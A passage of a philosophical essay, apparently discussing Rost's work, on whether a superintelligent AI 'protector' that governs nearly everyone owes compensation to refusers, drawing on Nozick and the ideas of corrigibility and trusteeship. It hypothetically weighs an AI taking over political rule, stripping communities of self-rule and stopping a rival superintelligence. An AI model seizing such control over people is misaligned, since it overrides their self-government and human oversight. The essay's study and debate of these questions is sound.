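The principle of compensation, by contrast, covers only disadvantages compared with the normal situation. When nearly everyone lives under the protector, the normal situation is to have no say over its decisions. Losing self-rule would then leave Ruth where her neighbours already were, and the protector would owe her nothing for it. As more people joined, the protector could more easily take self-rule from the rest without compensating them.

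Self-rule may have a price. Nozick held that people may permit others to do anything to them, so Ruth may sell her court, and a community may vote unanimously to disband and divide the money. If she would have sold for 5 million dollars, one could say that 5 million fully compensates her. But when she sells, she is still deciding how she will live. If the protector takes the court and leaves her the money, it has made that decision for her, and a larger payment wouldn't change that. Rost cites the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal for the view that local government has a value of its own, because it lets communities govern themselves in matters that mainly affect them. On this view Ruth has lost something even if the protector judges every case better than her court did.

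She may also have lost the ability to change her mind, whereas a client of Nozick's agency can cancel. Rost describes a theory, taken from the legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent, that a ruler is like a trustee. People need not have chosen the trustee, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must be revocable. This theory is more favorable to a protector than Nozick's, since it doesn't require Ruth's consent. But the protector can't make the arrangement revocable by paying her.

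The protector could offer to pay Ruth for giving up the chance to leave, but that chance is valuable to her mainly if the protector turns cruel. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it will. Ruth would want a large payment if that happened, but a cruel protector would not pay her, and it could take back whatever it had already paid.

An AI that accepted shutdown would be better. Rost discusses this property, called corrigibility. A corrigible AI cooperates when people correct it or switch it off, even if it has a motive to resist. But if the 9,000 clients held the switch, Ruth would still depend on them.

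Ruth may also think the protector's rule is wrong, whatever it does for her. Rothbard's anarchist thought this too, and Nozick's clients owed him nothing for his grief. A rich protector could pay for grief, but the money might make things worse for someone who thinks cashing the cheque would mean accepting the rule. If the protector left the money in an account for her, it would have offered her compensation, but it would be hard to say that she had been compensated.

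A protector with enough resources could try to repay Ruth in kind. It might give her community land, perhaps a valley or an island, where it would not interfere with anyone who stayed willingly. Nozick's agency could not have afforded this for everyone who refused its protection. This land would come closer than any sum of money to replacing what Ruth had lost, but only because she would be governing herself again.

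### A refuser with little left to complain of

The case for the protector is much stronger when the refuser is dangerous. Suppose the protector stops Joe only on the 8 occasions when he is about to punish an innocent client, and shows him how it knew the client was innocent. It also compensates him for everything he lost by being stopped, including the satisfaction he missed, at the value he would have put on it beforehand.

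Joe refused to let the protector interfere, but the 8 people he was about to beat refused too, so his refusal doesn't settle what happens to them. Stopping him didn't take away his self-rule, because governing himself never included deciding whether other people were guilty and hurting them. He has the money, and he can run the rest of his life as he likes. If he still thinks the protector was wrong, he needs a better reason than that it stopped him.

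Joe can still make Sparrow's complaint about living at a master's mercy. But the clients can make the same complaint, even on days when the protector does nothing, and paying him for the 8 occasions was never meant to address it.

The person who builds a rival superintelligence has a stronger complaint. Suppose he has spent 50 million dollars on a machine whose motives nobody can check, and the protector may rightly stop him because of the danger. The protector repays the 50 million and adds whatever profit he could have expected. If he wanted to get rich, he has lost nothing. But he may have built the machine so that he would not have to depend on the protector, and now he depends on it completely. The ban may still be right, because other people's lives were at risk, but the money does not compensate him for the independence he wanted.
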